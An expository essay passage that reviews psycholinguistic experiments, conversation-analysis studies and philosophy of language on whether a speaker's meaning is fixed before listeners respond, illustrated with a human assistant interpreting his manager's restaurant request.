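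Evidence about what people do later is more useful. Mylopoulos and Pacherie discuss Peter Gollwitzer's research on *implementation intentions*, plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". For example, someone might decide to collect her prescription if she passes the pharmacy on the way home. Mylopoulos and Pacherie report ample evidence that people who make such plans are more likely to achieve their goals than people who only set goals. Gollwitzer's explanation is that seeing the pharmacy prompts the action automatically, so she doesn't have to decide again.

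Chater could reply that the plan is just another remembered precedent. But if a precedent can last for days, exclude other options and guide what a person does, it functions as Bratman expects an intention to, and the disagreement about plans would be mostly about what to call them.

His view is more persuasive where a person has no precedent to draw on. If the assistant asks the manager why the restaurant shouldn't be too far away, she might say that some of the team have to get home to their children, and she might have thought of this only when he asked. But if she put the dinner in her diary on Monday and has kept Friday evening free since, she had already chosen Friday when he asked.

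## What do experiments show about how precisely people mean and understand?

The manager's diary shows that she chose Friday before anyone asked, but people rarely leave such a record of what they had in mind. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have instead measured how precisely readers understand sentences and how precisely speakers choose their words. They have found plenty of imprecision in both. It is harder to tell whether any of it comes from unsettled intentions, because a person can express a definite thought in a vague sentence, or in one that the listener misunderstands.

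### Misreadings that survive correction

Most people who read "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" first think Anna dressed the baby. Then they reach "spit up", which needs a subject, and the only grammatical reading is that the baby spit up while Anna dressed herself. Linguists call this a *garden-path sentence* because it leads readers to a wrong interpretation before they can correct it.

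In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) tested whether readers fully correct their first misreading. In one experiment, 16 students read sentences like this at their own pace and answered questions such as "Did Anna dress the baby?" They also read versions with the two halves reversed, in which the baby spit up on the bed "while Anna dressed". This order doesn't mislead readers. The table shows how often the students wrongly answered yes.

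| Type of verb | Misleading order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Like "dressed" | 65.6% | 12.5% |
| Like "wrote" | 75.0% | 49.0% |

The second row shows why the researchers needed verbs like "dressed". If a letter fell off the table while Susan wrote, a reader may reasonably guess that she was writing that letter, and about half the answers were yes even when the word order didn't invite a misreading. But "Anna dressed" means that she dressed herself, so guessing can't explain why so many readers thought she dressed the baby.

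Readers were as confident in these wrong answers as in right ones, with average ratings of 3.38 and 3.30 out of 4. In another experiment, 24 students read about a steak that fell to the floor as Harry chewed. They correctly said about 90% of the time that the steak had fallen, but most also said that Harry had chewed it. They had understood that the steak fell without giving up their first reading, in which Harry was chewing it.

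*Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) reviews later experiments of this kind. Japanese readers kept their first reading even when nothing else in the sentence made it a plausible guess. Czech readers also made more mistakes after garden-path sentences, but some were misreadings that the word order had never suggested. The researcher in the Czech study concluded that such sentences are simply hard to understand. On either explanation, the confidence ratings suggest that readers came away with a definite but false belief, rather than leaving a detail open.

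### The Moses illusion

People can also miss a mistake in a simple sentence. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that participants missed the mistake in four such questions 52.3% of the time, even though the experimenters had warned them that some questions might be distorted. When a second experiment put Moses at the start of a statement and asked whether it was true or false, the figure fell to 26.5%.

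Goldberg and Ferreira (2022) point out in *Good-enough language production* that "two" might be the better answer in an ordinary conversation. Speakers rarely try to trick their listeners, and someone who asks about Moses and the Ark has almost certainly mixed up the names. The participants didn't notice the slip, so they weren't deliberately correcting for it. But a habit of listening for the gist would often lead them to what an honest speaker meant, even when they missed a mistake in her wording.

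### Who scratched herself?

Some sentences stay ambiguous to the end, which makes them a better test of whether readers leave an ambiguity unresolved. Swets, Desmet and Clifton (2008), in *Underspecification of syntactic ambiguities*, gave readers sentences like "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated." Either woman could have done the scratching. Two comparison versions replaced the maid with a son, so "himself" could refer only to the son and "herself" only to the princess.

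The researchers divided 144 students into three equal groups. After every sentence, one group answered questions about who did what, such as whether the princess scratched in public. Another group answered only easy questions, such as "Was anyone humiliated?" The third answered easy questions now and then.

Students given easy questions read the words after the pronoun faster in the ambiguous sentence than in either clear version. This suggests they saved time by not deciding who had scratched. Students who expected harder questions spent longer on the pronoun, averaging 586 milliseconds, compared with 449 and 472 in the other groups. They did not read the ambiguous sentence faster than both clear versions.

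But even these more careful readers took longer to answer questions about ambiguous sentences than about clear ones. Swets and colleagues infer that the readers often hadn't decided between the two women while reading, and had to choose when the question appeared. They chose the princess 57.8% of the time.

According to a rival theory, readers always choose an interpretation, whichever comes to mind first, and they read the ambiguous sentence quickly because nothing later in it can prove them wrong. Defenders of this theory could explain the slow answers by saying that the question prompts readers to look for a second interpretation. Swets and colleagues call this explanation reasonable but say there is no independent reason to believe it.

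Logacev considers their evidence inconclusive and presents a reading experiment in Turkish that counts against the idea that readers leave ambiguities open to save effort. According to a later statistical analysis of the data from Swets and colleagues, which Frances also describes, readers rarely do this, if they do it at all.

Another experiment in Frances's review used the sentence "Every boy climbed a tree", which leaves open whether the boys all climbed the same one. Most people assume there were several trees. Yet readers who expected no questions read a follow-up sentence about "the tree" as quickly as one about "the trees". Readers slowed down at "the tree" only if they knew they would have to say how many trees there were.

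Everyday requests contain the same ambiguity. If the manager writes "Order a pizza for everyone", the assistant may read the message without considering whether she wants one large pizza or one each, but he has to consider it when he places the order.

The evidence about single words is less clear. In another study that Frances describes, people read that an old man "headed for the bank", and later heard "bank" and gave the first related word that came to mind. If the sentence had mentioned swimming before "bank", they were more likely to think of rivers. If it mentioned swimming afterwards, this happened only when they had also had to judge whether another word was related to the sentence. The less attentive readers, who did not have this task, may have left the meaning of "bank" open, as the good-enough account proposes. But they may equally have thought of money straight away and never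 reconsidered.

### Stopping when the task is done

*Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro, 2002) proposed that many of these findings arise because people often don't work out the complete structure and meaning of a sentence. *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* (Ferreira and Patson, 2007) described people as forming a representation that is good enough for the task. For example, someone who only has to say whether anyone was humiliated can stop before deciding who scratched.

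*Good-enough processing, home language proficiency, cognitive skills, and task effects* describes the mechanism as two routes that run at the same time. One works through the sentence's grammar and is accurate but slow. The other relies on rules of thumb and experience, and can produce an interpretation before the first has finished. For example, the first noun in an English sentence usually names whoever performs the action, and dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs. Both lead to the wrong reading of "The dog was bitten by the man", and people often misread such sentences.

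Frances found 531 works that cited the 2002 paper, but only 21 that tested its main claims directly on healthy adults, with mixed results. Frances also complains that the theory is too vague to be proved wrong, since researchers disagree about what counts as an ambiguity and can often explain the same result either way.

*On the Shallow Processing (Dis)Advantage* discusses the sentence "Some girl pushed every boy", which could mean that one girl pushed all the boys or that a different girl pushed each one. It is also hard to decide whether a listener's interpretation is good enough, because that seems to depend on which of these the speaker intended.

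Suppose a teacher saw one girl push every boy in the playground. A pupil who hears the sentence and imagines several girls has misunderstood her. Now suppose she saw only that all the boys were muddy, and each told her that a girl had pushed him. She doesn't know how many girls there were, so a pupil who leaves the number open has understood everything she meant. His interpretation is the same whether or not she had a number in mind, so we can't learn from it whether she did.

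### Vague words for exact messages

Speakers take shortcuts too. When the best word doesn't come to mind quickly, they use an easier one that is close enough. Goldberg and Ferreira call this *good-enough production* and quote someone who asks whether a house has "a tea thingy", then tries "a hot water source" before remembering the word "kettle". That speaker knew exactly what to look for in the kitchen, even though their first description was vague.

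Researchers usually can't check what a speaker had in mind, so they can't tell whether a vague word matches a vague thought. Koranda, Zettersten and MacDonald (2022), in *Good-Enough Production*, avoided this problem by showing participants what to communicate. Across four versions of a computer game, 181 adults learned eight invented words for compass directions 45 degrees apart. They practised four of the words four times as often as the others. Then they saw an arrow and typed a word to tell elves where to dig for treasure.

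The arrow often pointed between two of the directions players had learned. In the first two versions, players earned points for each answer, and closeness to the arrow's direction counted for much more than speed. Even so, they tended to overuse the words they had practised most. For example, a player shown an arrow at 39 degrees might type a familiar word for 15 degrees when a rarer word for 60 degrees was slightly closer. The point at which players switched between words shifted by an estimated 3.1 to 7.2 degrees in favour of the familiar ones.

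Forgetting explains little of this, because most players could still produce the rare words correctly at the end. When Koranda and colleagues included only players who remembered every word, the effect remained in three of the four versions but was no longer statistically significant in the fourth.

The players could see exactly where the arrow pointed, so they had a precise message but chose a less precise word for it. The manager may likewise have a particular kind of restaurant in mind and say "nice" because it is the first suitable word that occurs to her.

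Ambiguous grammar is also a poor guide to what a speaker has decided. *Effect of ambiguity and lexical availability on syntactic and lexical production* (Ferreira and Dell, 2000) reports six experiments on when people say "that" in sentences like "The coach knew that you missed practice." Without "that", a listener who has heard only "The coach knew you" may briefly think the coach knew them personally. Speakers did not consistently add "that" to prevent this. They tended to leave it out when the words that came next were easy to bring to mind.

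Arnold and colleagues (2004) found that speakers don't rearrange their phrases to make clear which words belong together. Their word order depends more on factors such as how long or complex each phrase is. This doesn't suggest that the speakers were unsure what they meant, since people who know what they are trying to say may not notice that their words allow another interpretation.

### Thinking that one has been clear

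Speakers also misjudge how well they have conveyed their meaning. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one particular meaning. For example, "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle" leaves it unclear who is on the bicycle. The speakers overestimated how often their listeners understood the intended meaning.

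People who overheard the sentences and knew which meaning the speaker intended did not systematically overestimate the speaker's success. So the overconfidence seems to come from speaking, and not just from knowing the intended meaning.

According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, even speakers who had been warned thought their intonation had made their meaning clear. Boaz Keysar compared them to people who think a lottery ticket is more likely to win if they choose the numbers themselves. Speakers were less overconfident when a single word was ambiguous, perhaps because they realised that tone of voice would not help.

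A later study, quoted in Language Log's *Illusions of understanding*, found that speakers and listeners both greatly overestimated how well they had communicated. Chinese speakers tried to convey the meanings of phrases to Chinese listeners. Listeners thought they had identified the right meaning 85% of the time, and speakers thought listeners had done so 70% of the time. These estimates were too high by 41 and 26 percentage points, so the true figure was about 44%. When 120 Americans heard recordings of the same speakers, they also overestimated how much they had understood, even though they didn't know the language.

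Familiarity can make people more overconfident about how well they communicate. Savitsky and colleagues (2011) found that people overestimate how well their friends and spouses understand them. A friend may well understand more than a stranger would, but less than the speaker expects. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among listeners. Italians overestimated their understanding of a speaker more when listening to Spanish than to Northern Jiangsu Chinese, while native Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs more when listening to Northern Jiangsu Chinese.

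An assistant who has worked for the manager for years should therefore be careful about assuming that she would have mentioned a price limit if she had one. She may have a firm limit and believe he already knows it. Overestimating how well he understands her makes her more likely to leave details unsaid, but it is not evidence that she has left them undecided.

### What would show that a speaker had not decided?

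The experimenters gave Keysar and Henly's speakers and the players in the treasure hunt a definite message to convey. That was a sensible way to measure how well people express themselves, but it left no room for undecided speakers. The reading experiments can't reveal undecided speakers either. The researchers wrote the sentence about the maid and the princess to be ambiguous, and no speaker had seen either woman scratch herself, so a reader who left open which woman did was not missing anything that someone had meant.

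Goldberg and Ferreira ask whether all speech is only "good enough", since words may never match an intended message perfectly. Even if it is, the message itself could be complete. Per Linell makes a different suggestion, that speakers begin with a partly vague intention. Testing it would require people to produce messages of their own.

An experimenter could ask people to plan a meal for a group and write their own instructions to a caterer. Some would probably write something like "a pizza for everyone". The experimenter could then ask how many pizzas they had meant, varying the wording and the order of the options from person to person. If the answers changed with the wording or order, that would suggest many of the writers had not decided. If the answers stayed the same, some writers might have decided beforehand, while others might have reached the same obvious answer only when asked.

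Response times could help to separate these groups. Swets and colleagues took slow answers as a sign that readers were deciding on the spot, and the same reasoning could apply to writers. But a writer might also be slow because she is trying to remember. The experimenter would need to compare her response time with how long she takes to answer questions about details she had certainly settled, such as a budget she had chosen and written down before she began.

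Asking writers about the pizzas in advance might prompt a decision they would not otherwise have made. To check for this, the experimenter could ask only half of them beforehand and see whether the others write different instructions or give different answers later. The experimenter also could not simply trust a writer who says she meant one each all along, because people will sincerely defend choices they never made.

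Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would show only how often people leave such details open in the requests it included. The assistant has to deal with one message from one person. Unlike the readers in these experiments, he can reply, and in Herbert Clark's studies of conversation, people often settle what their words refer to by talking it through.

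## Do speaker and listener settle the meaning together?

Suppose the assistant has found a restaurant he likes and writes back, "Is twenty-five minutes on the tram too far?" The manager replies, "No, that's fine." They now agree about how to read "not too far", but the exchange may have done any of three things:

- She may already have been happy with a journey of that length. The exchange then *reveals* her intent.
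- She may never have thought about journey times. The exchange then *completes* her intent, by adding a detail that fits what she had already settled.
- She may have had somewhere within walking distance in mind, and let it go to avoid seeming fussy. Someone might hold that what she meant is nonetheless whatever the two of them end up treating as her meaning. On that view, the agreed reading *replaces* the one she had in mind.

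Those two claims are compatible, since a single reply can reveal some details of what the speaker meant and complete others. The claim that agreement replaces intent is more radical, because it would apply even to a speaker who had decided everything in advance.

### How a reply shows what someone understood

Conversation analysts study recordings of ordinary talk, using transcripts that mark pauses and overlapping speech. The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, a founder of the field, argued that people constantly show how they have understood each other, usually without trying to. In *Repair after Next Turn* (1992), he gives the example of answering "How are you?" with "Fine". The person answering shows that she thinks the other speaker has finished, has asked a question, and doesn't want a detailed account of her health. If he then says "That's good", he shows that he takes her answer as good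 news and doesn't need to hear more.

People also have several chances to fix a misunderstanding, and they usually take an early one. In one of Schegloff's recordings, Marcia tells her ex-husband that the top of their son's car was "ripped off". This could mean torn, so before he can misread it, she adds that somebody helped themselves. He then checks his understanding by saying "Stolen", and she confirms it.

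### "No, I don't mean X, I mean Y"

Sometimes neither person notices a problem until the listener has responded. Just after a hurricane, a press officer named Annie asks the chief engineer at a civil defence headquarters which ones are closed and which are open. He points to places on a map. Annie tells him she means the roads, not the shelters. "Oh!" he says, and after eight seconds he checks that she wants the closed ones and starts naming streets.

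Schegloff calls Annie's correction a *third-position repair*, because it follows her question and the engineer's mistaken answer. Such a repair has up to four parts, which nearly always come in the same order:

1. a word such as "no", which warns the listener that a correction is coming;
2. an acceptance of what the listener has just said, mostly when the listener has heard a complaint and offered an apology or excuse;
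3. a rejection of the listener's understanding ("I don't mean X");
4. a new version of the original remark ("I mean Y").

Annie uses only the last two. The acceptance appears in a telephone call between two sisters, Portia and Agnes. Portia says she will probably see Agnes one of these days, and Agnes explains why she couldn't visit. Portia answers that she knows and isn't asking Agnes to come. Agnes understood every word but mistook Portia's way of ending the call for a complaint.

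The new version comes last because it gives the listener a second chance to respond. Speakers who start it too early sometimes break off after "I mean", add the part they skipped, and begin again.

Sometimes the listener notices the mistake. A visiting researcher asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. When he asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall, she says, "Oh, you want one." She had apparently thought he only needed to look up a date.

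These cases are good evidence that talking can reveal intent. Annie could tell straight away that the engineer had given her the wrong kind of answer, which is easiest to explain if she already had roads in mind. But people don't correct every mistake they notice. In another call, Betty asks whether Ann's husband has been playing golf. Ann thinks the question is about her and complains that she won't be allowed in a boat for a long time. Betty sympathises, then asks about the husband again as if for the first time. Schegloff adds that a speaker may never return to the misunderstood remark, so an assistant who hears no objection can't be sure he has understood.

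### Finding a name for a figure

Annie and the engineer needed only one correction. In an experiment described in Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs's *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986), eight pairs of Stanford students had to work harder to identify what they were talking about. The two students in each pair sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with an identical set of twelve cards showing abstract figures made from the seven pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a particular order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the other set the same way. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with the cards in a new order each time.

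One director began by comparing a figure to a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round this had become "the ice skater". The same thing happened across the experiment:

| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures placed after one simple description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |

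Matchers helped produce the descriptions. When one director described a figure as a person putting a shoe on, the matcher repeated the phrase as a question. The matcher accepted the description only after the director added that the person was facing left and seemed to be sitting down.

Directors used fewer words only partly because the matcher had fewer cards left to choose from. This made a difference within the first round, when each new position took an average of 4.6 fewer words than the one before. In the sixth round, the drop was only 0.4 words per position, even though the cards ran out just as quickly. By then the pairs had descriptions that worked however many cards were left. Practice alone doesn't seem to explain the shortening either. In earlier experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

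The order of the cards determined which figure the directors meant, so that was settled before they spoke. But before the first round, "the ice skater" was not yet the name of any particular figure. The students established that between them, and a stranger who joined in the sixth round would have had to ask which figure it was.

### Understanding well enough to go on

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that a speaker hasn't succeeded in telling or asking somebody something until both people have reason to think the listener understood. They divide this process, which they call *grounding*, into two phases. In the *presentation phase*, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the *acceptance phase*, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, as the matcher did when she said "okay" to report that she had found the card. The process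 is complete when both believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes.

One of their examples comes from a collection of secretly recorded British conversations. A man asks how much time Norman gets off work. His friend says "pardon", and the man repeats the question. The friend then says "oh" and answers that it is only Friday and Monday. Answering "about six hundred pounds a month" would have shown that the friend had misunderstood. Since the first man doesn't correct the answer, both can now assume that he has asked his question.

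Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence that a listener can give, from roughly the weakest to the strongest:

1. continuing to pay attention;
2. moving on to a relevant next remark;
3. saying "yes" or "uh huh", or nodding;
4. showing what one has understood, for example with a paraphrase;
5. repeating the speaker's words exactly.

This seems to require an endless exchange, because the speaker has to understand the listener's "uh huh", and the listener has to know that the speaker understood it. Clark and Schaefer reply that people expect weaker evidence of understanding at each step. For instance, when a librarian reads out a book's number, the borrower might repeat it, the librarian might say "yes", and the borrower might just say thank you.

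On this account, asking a question successfully takes two people, but it doesn't follow that the listener helps determine which question was asked. Clark and Schaefer define success as the listener's understanding *what the speaker meant*. If that phrase referred only to whatever the two people ended up agreeing on, they could never agree on a wrong interpretation.

Grounding only requires people to understand each other "well enough for current purposes", so the assistant and the manager can ground "not too far" well enough to book one restaurant without settling which others would have been too far.

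### The meaning that both people act on

Elder and Haugh (2018), in *The interactional achievement of speaker meaning*, give the listener a larger part in determining meaning. They focus on a remark's *operative meaning*, the meaning that the people in the conversation come to treat as shared. It may take three or more turns to emerge.

In their main example, Chad is standing in a hallway with his 15-month-old son. He asks Debbie whether she is going to be free from 1:30 to 2:30. There are at least three ways to take this:

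- (a) Will you be free then?
- (b) Will you be free then to watch my son?
- (c) Can you watch my son then?

Debbie says that she thinks so, and asks whether he wants her to watch the boy. "Yeah," says Chad. Elder and Haugh represent each person's reading of the original question separately at each moment, and distinguish private readings from those that people make public by what they say. If *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the times of the three turns, and *t*₀ is just before Chad speaks, the model looks like this:

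| Time | Private reading | Public reading |
|---|---|---|
| *t*₀ | Chad's own idea of what he is asking | none yet |
| *t*₁ | Debbie's idea of what he is asking | Chad's question allows (a), (b) or (c) |
| *t*₂ | Chad's idea of how she has taken it | Debbie answers (a), then suggests (b) or (c) |
| *t*₃ | Debbie's idea of how he has taken her reply | Chad confirms (c) |

The operative meaning is therefore (c), a request to watch his son. Nobody could have known this from the question alone, because each public reading depends on the one before. If Debbie had asked whether he wanted to meet about a research paper, and he had said yes, the same question would have had a different operative meaning.

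At *t*₃ a speaker can correct the listener, confirm that she is right, or change his own view of what his remark meant to match hers. Chad's "Yeah" could be either of the last two. He may have planned to ask for help, or he may have been finding out whether she was free and then been glad of the offer, so Elder and Haugh decline to infer what he intended at *t*₀ from what he says at *t*₃.

Another of their examples shows why they are cautious. Mike is eating biscuits at the home of Mary, his old music teacher. She says she hasn't given him a plate but there is one in the cupboard if he wants one. He says he should be okay. She asks if he's all right, he asks if she would like a plate, and she says it would be less messy. He fetches one for each of them. Mary may have wanted two plates from the start and been too polite to ask, or she may have noticed the crumbs after he turned down her offer,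 and the recording is compatible with both.

The operative meaning may match an earlier intention in the case of Chad and Mary, but it does not in a case Clark reported from his own experience. *Negotiating What Is Said in the Face of Miscommunication* (Elder, 2019) describes how Clark ordered hot tea, specifying English breakfast. The waitress asked, "That was Earl Grey?" and he said, "Right." Clark wrote that he had intended one thing and changed his mind. He suggested that speakers let a mistake stand when it seems too trivial, disruptive or embarrassing to correct.

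Elder concludes that the meaning Clark and the waitress produced together was a request for Earl Grey. The waitress got the kind of tea wrong, but her reading still served his wider goal of ordering a hot tea, so he could accept it. Elder responds to the objection that this was simply a misunderstanding by arguing that it was one only from Clark's point of view, since from the waitress's point of view he had confirmed that she was right.

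The agreement changed what Clark was ordering, though not what he had meant when he first spoke. The waitress was right to bring Earl Grey, but if a friend at the table had asked, "Didn't you want English breakfast?", he could truthfully have answered, "I did, but this is fine."

### What other people can hold a speaker to

We have good reason to want a notion of meaning that covers what Clark agreed to, because once he has said "Right", he can't complain when the Earl Grey arrives. Haugh (2013), in *Speaker meaning and accountability in interaction*, distinguishes what a speaker intends from what others can hold the speaker accountable for having meant. This accountability involves rights and responsibilities, so people sometimes argue about how far it extends. Speakers can also reduce it, for example by leaving something unsaid.

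What a speaker intended can differ from what he is accountable for having meant. Clark became accountable for an order he had not intended. The opposite may have happened when a man called Sirl and his house guest, Michael, arrived outside the bathroom at the same moment. In Elder and Haugh's account, Sirl asks what time Michael is leaving. Michael asks if he is in a hurry, and Sirl says no, he is just asking, but stays where he is. After two seconds, Michael offers to let him go first, and he accepts. Sirl probably wanted the bathroom all along, but he avoided becoming accountable for asking for it.

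Haugh leaves open whether this social notion of meaning can be reconciled with the traditional one based on intention. The two need not conflict if they answer different questions. A manager who says "That's fine" to the tram ride is accountable for approving it and can't fairly blame her assistant for booking the restaurant. But her approval doesn't settle whether a long journey was among the things she had in mind when she first wrote to him.

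### Does "I meant" prove an earlier intention?

Speakers seem to assume that they meant something definite before their listeners responded. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a man asks who evaluates a property. A woman answers that the surveyor does, and he says no, he *meant* who decides what price it goes on the market at. He uses the past tense, and if the meaning of his question emerged only from their exchange, it is hard to see what he could be reporting or why she should accept his correction. So when people repair a misunderstanding, which is the main evidence that they settle meaning together, they seem to presuppose that one of them had already settled it alone.

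Elder and Haugh can reply that they never deny this. Their model includes the speaker's private reading at *t*₀, and they say only that observers can't recover it with certainty. This answers the objection, but it also means their account doesn't support the claim that agreement replaces intent.

A bolder reply is that saying "I meant" is just another move in the conversation, one people can make regardless of what they had in mind before. Schegloff (1987), in *Some sources of misunderstanding in talk-in-interaction*, is careful to describe such repairs as dealing with an "apparent, or claimed" misunderstanding. He thinks listeners validate the claim when they change their response, as the engineer did when he turned from shelters to roads. But the engineer would have done the same if Annie had only just decided to ask about roads, so his response shows that he accepted her correction, not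 that it accurately reported what she had meant earlier.

Speakers sometimes have a motive for adjusting their reports of what they meant. During the Vietnam War, a man called a radio programme and insisted that American troops were "there" on behalf of the United Nations. The host, who had been comparing Vietnam with Korea, told him to check his facts. Later the man rang back with a page from the *World Almanac*. When the host realised that the page was about Korea, the man said he had been talking about Korea all along, and the host apologised. Schegloff takes him at his word, and the earlier conversation had indeed moved back and forth between the two countries. But the man also had a motive to say he meant Korea, because he was right about Korea, according to the almanac. People will sincerely defend choices they never made, so he might have believed his explanation even if it was wrong.

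Some such reports are still worth something. A speaker who rejects an answer must have some standard for calling it wrong. She might acquire that standard on hearing the answer, as Mary may have done on seeing the crumbs, but often its source is clear. In another of Schegloff's calls, Belle is arranging to visit her old friend Alice, who suggests having a bite to eat. Belle tells her not to prepare anything. Alice replies that she won't, and that they will just have whatever there is. Belle says that she doesn't mean that. She explains that she will be spending the day with someone else and the two of them will go out to lunch, so a cup of coffee would be fine.

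Alice's reply was wrong because Belle's plans for the day had already ruled out lunch with Alice. But nothing suggests that Belle had thought about coffee before she mentioned it. "I don't mean X" therefore requires less of a speaker than "I mean Y" appears to. To reject a reading, a speaker needs only a partial plan that excludes it, and she can fill in the rest as she explains herself. Belle's correction may have revealed one part of her intent and completed another.

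### When people don't reach an agreement

If agreement replaced intent, a speaker whose listener never agreed with her would have meant nothing. Elder discusses a customer who wants to buy a television but has rung a repair centre by mistake. The representative asks, "Seventeen inch?", wanting to know the size of the broken set. The customer thinks this is a suggestion and says, "Okay," and a pause follows. Elder says that from the pair's point of view, nothing has been said, because they have not settled on a shared reading of the question.

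That may be a fair description of what they have in common, but the representative knew what he was asking. His confusion at "Okay" makes sense only because he had asked about the size of a set he thought the customer owned. Clark's term for his cup of tea, an "accepted misconstrual", also implies a prior meaning, since a listener can only misconstrue a speaker who already meant something else.

The claim that conversation completes intent is easier to defend. Elder (2024), in *Pragmatic Inference*, discusses speakers who ask, "Would you like a coffee or…?" and trail off. The listener can treat this as a yes-or-no question, ask for tea or beer, or propose doing something else. The speaker may have left the question open on purpose, in which case a listener who asks for a beer isn't discovering what the speaker had in mind. Clark calls this an *elective construal*, because the speaker offers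 the listener a choice of readings. The manager does something similar when she leaves the choice of restaurant to her assistant.

Her "No, that's fine" is enough for him to book the table. It is weaker evidence of what she wanted when she wrote to him, and he should hesitate before choosing restaurants twenty-five minutes away for every future dinner. He might learn more by asking an open question, such as how far she would like people to travel, because she could not answer it just by agreeing. But if she is on a plane when the restaurant needs an answer, he will have to decide without her help what her message allows.

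## Can shared language fix what was meant when the speaker's mind does not?

While the manager is on the plane, the assistant has only her message to rely on. But she wrote it in English, and she doesn't decide on her own what English words mean. If the English meaning of "not too far" covers a twenty-five-minute tram ride, her message may contain the answer to his question even though she never considered it.

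*Intentionalists* reject this suggestion because they hold that an utterance means what the speaker intends by it. Grice, the best known of them, could still tell the assistant to study her words closely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an intentionalist can separate the speaker's intention, which makes it true that she meant something, from the ways listeners discover it. The usual meaning of her words is good evidence of her intention, but it can't supply an intention she never had.

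### A poem in the sand

In *Against Theory* (1982), the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels defended the stronger view that meaning and intention are "identical" (quoted in Bewes, *What if?*). They imagined someone walking on a beach who finds a verse of Wordsworth written in the sand, and then sees a wave leave the next verse below it. The walker might suppose that the sea is alive, or that Wordsworth's ghost wrote the verses. Knapp and Michaels argue that if she decides the verses appeared by accident, she must also conclude that the marks only resemble words and have no meaning. If they are right, the rules of English cannot extend a meaning beyond what its author intended.

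*Intention, Interpretation, and the Balance of Theory* points out that a walker who is sure the verse is an accident can still read it, and could translate it for a friend who knows only French. She might be careful to say "It would mean..." instead of "It means...". This seems right, and it suggests that sentences have a meaning even when nobody is using them. But that meaning wouldn't help the assistant much. If a wave left the words "somewhere nice, not too far" in the sand, the assistant could translate them, but it would make no sense to ask whether the sea meant to rule out a place twenty-five minutes away.

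Bewes objects that readers often find things in a book that its author didn't intend. In *Playing in the Dark*, Toni Morrison showed how the history of African Americans can be read in the work of Edgar Allan Poe, Willa Cather and Ernest Hemingway, whatever those writers had in mind. Bewes concludes that intentions contribute to a work's meaning without determining it. That is plausible for novels, but if the assistant detects in the manager's message that she is worried about her team, he has learned something about her, not about what she asked him to book.

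### "There's glory for you!"

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says to Alice, "There's glory for you!" and explains that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument". When Alice protests, he replies that a word means just what he chooses it to mean. If intention alone fixes meaning, it is hard to say why he is wrong.

Alfred MacKay brought this charge against Keith Donnellan in 1968. Donnellan had argued that people use descriptions in two ways. Someone who finds Smith's mangled body might say, "Smith's murderer is insane," meaning whoever did it. Someone watching Jones behave strangely on trial for the murder might use the same sentence to talk about Jones. Donnellan called the second way the *referential use*, and thought the speaker refers to Jones even if Jones is innocent.

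*On Referring Referentially* (Woodfield, 2019) sets out MacKay's reply to Donnellan. MacKay argued that a speaker can make it clear whom he is talking about without referring to that person, because referring also requires suitable words. Donnellan's examples used descriptions that were almost right, such as calling a man's umbrella a walking stick. But if the speaker's intention is enough to make those descriptions refer, MacKay saw no reason why someone couldn't also refer to a book as "the rock on the table".

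Donnellan answered in *Putting Humpty Dumpty Together Again* (1968) that people can't intend whatever they like. A normal adult asked to flap his arms with the intention of flying can flap them, but he can't intend to fly, because he doesn't expect to take off. In the same way, you can't say "It's cold here" to the next person who comes in and mean that it's hot, unless you have some reason to expect to be understood. Humpty Dumpty had no such reason, since he tells Alice that of course she doesn't know what he means by "glory" until he explains it.

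In *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions* (2020), Michael Devitt denies any such limit on what a speaker can intend to communicate. The example of a golfer trying to hole a long putt also suggests that people can intend what they think unlikely. But the golfer has some chance of success, and Donnellan's point depends only on cases in which the speaker has no hope of it.

Woodfield suggests, as a compromise, that a description refers to the thing the speaker intends only if it fits that thing better than anything else in the context. "The rock on the table" then can't refer to a book lying next to a rock. But suppose there are two men with walking sticks and the speaker has noticed only one of the sticks. Woodfield accepts that "the man carrying a walking stick" then fails to refer, although the speaker had a particular man in mind.

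Donnellan's reply gives shared language a role in intentionalism, since people's expectations depend on how others use words. However, shared language only rules meanings out. It prevents the manager from writing "Friday" and meaning Tuesday, but it doesn't settle how far "not too far" is.

### Two intentions at once

Saul Kripke separated the contributions of language and speaker in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. "What is Jones doing?" asks one. "Raking the leaves," says the other. In their language the name "Jones" refers to Jones, so Jones is the *semantic referent*. But they are talking about the man they can see, so Smith is the *speaker's referent*, which Kripke defined as the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent. Each of them has a general intention to use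 "Jones" for Jones and a specific intention to talk about the man they see. Neither realises that these intentions concern different people.

David Kaplan described a harder case. A picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung on the wall behind him, but someone has replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice president. Unaware of the change, Kaplan points behind him without turning round and says, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." Kaplan concluded that he had said something false about the picture of Agnew, though he was thinking of the one of Carnap.

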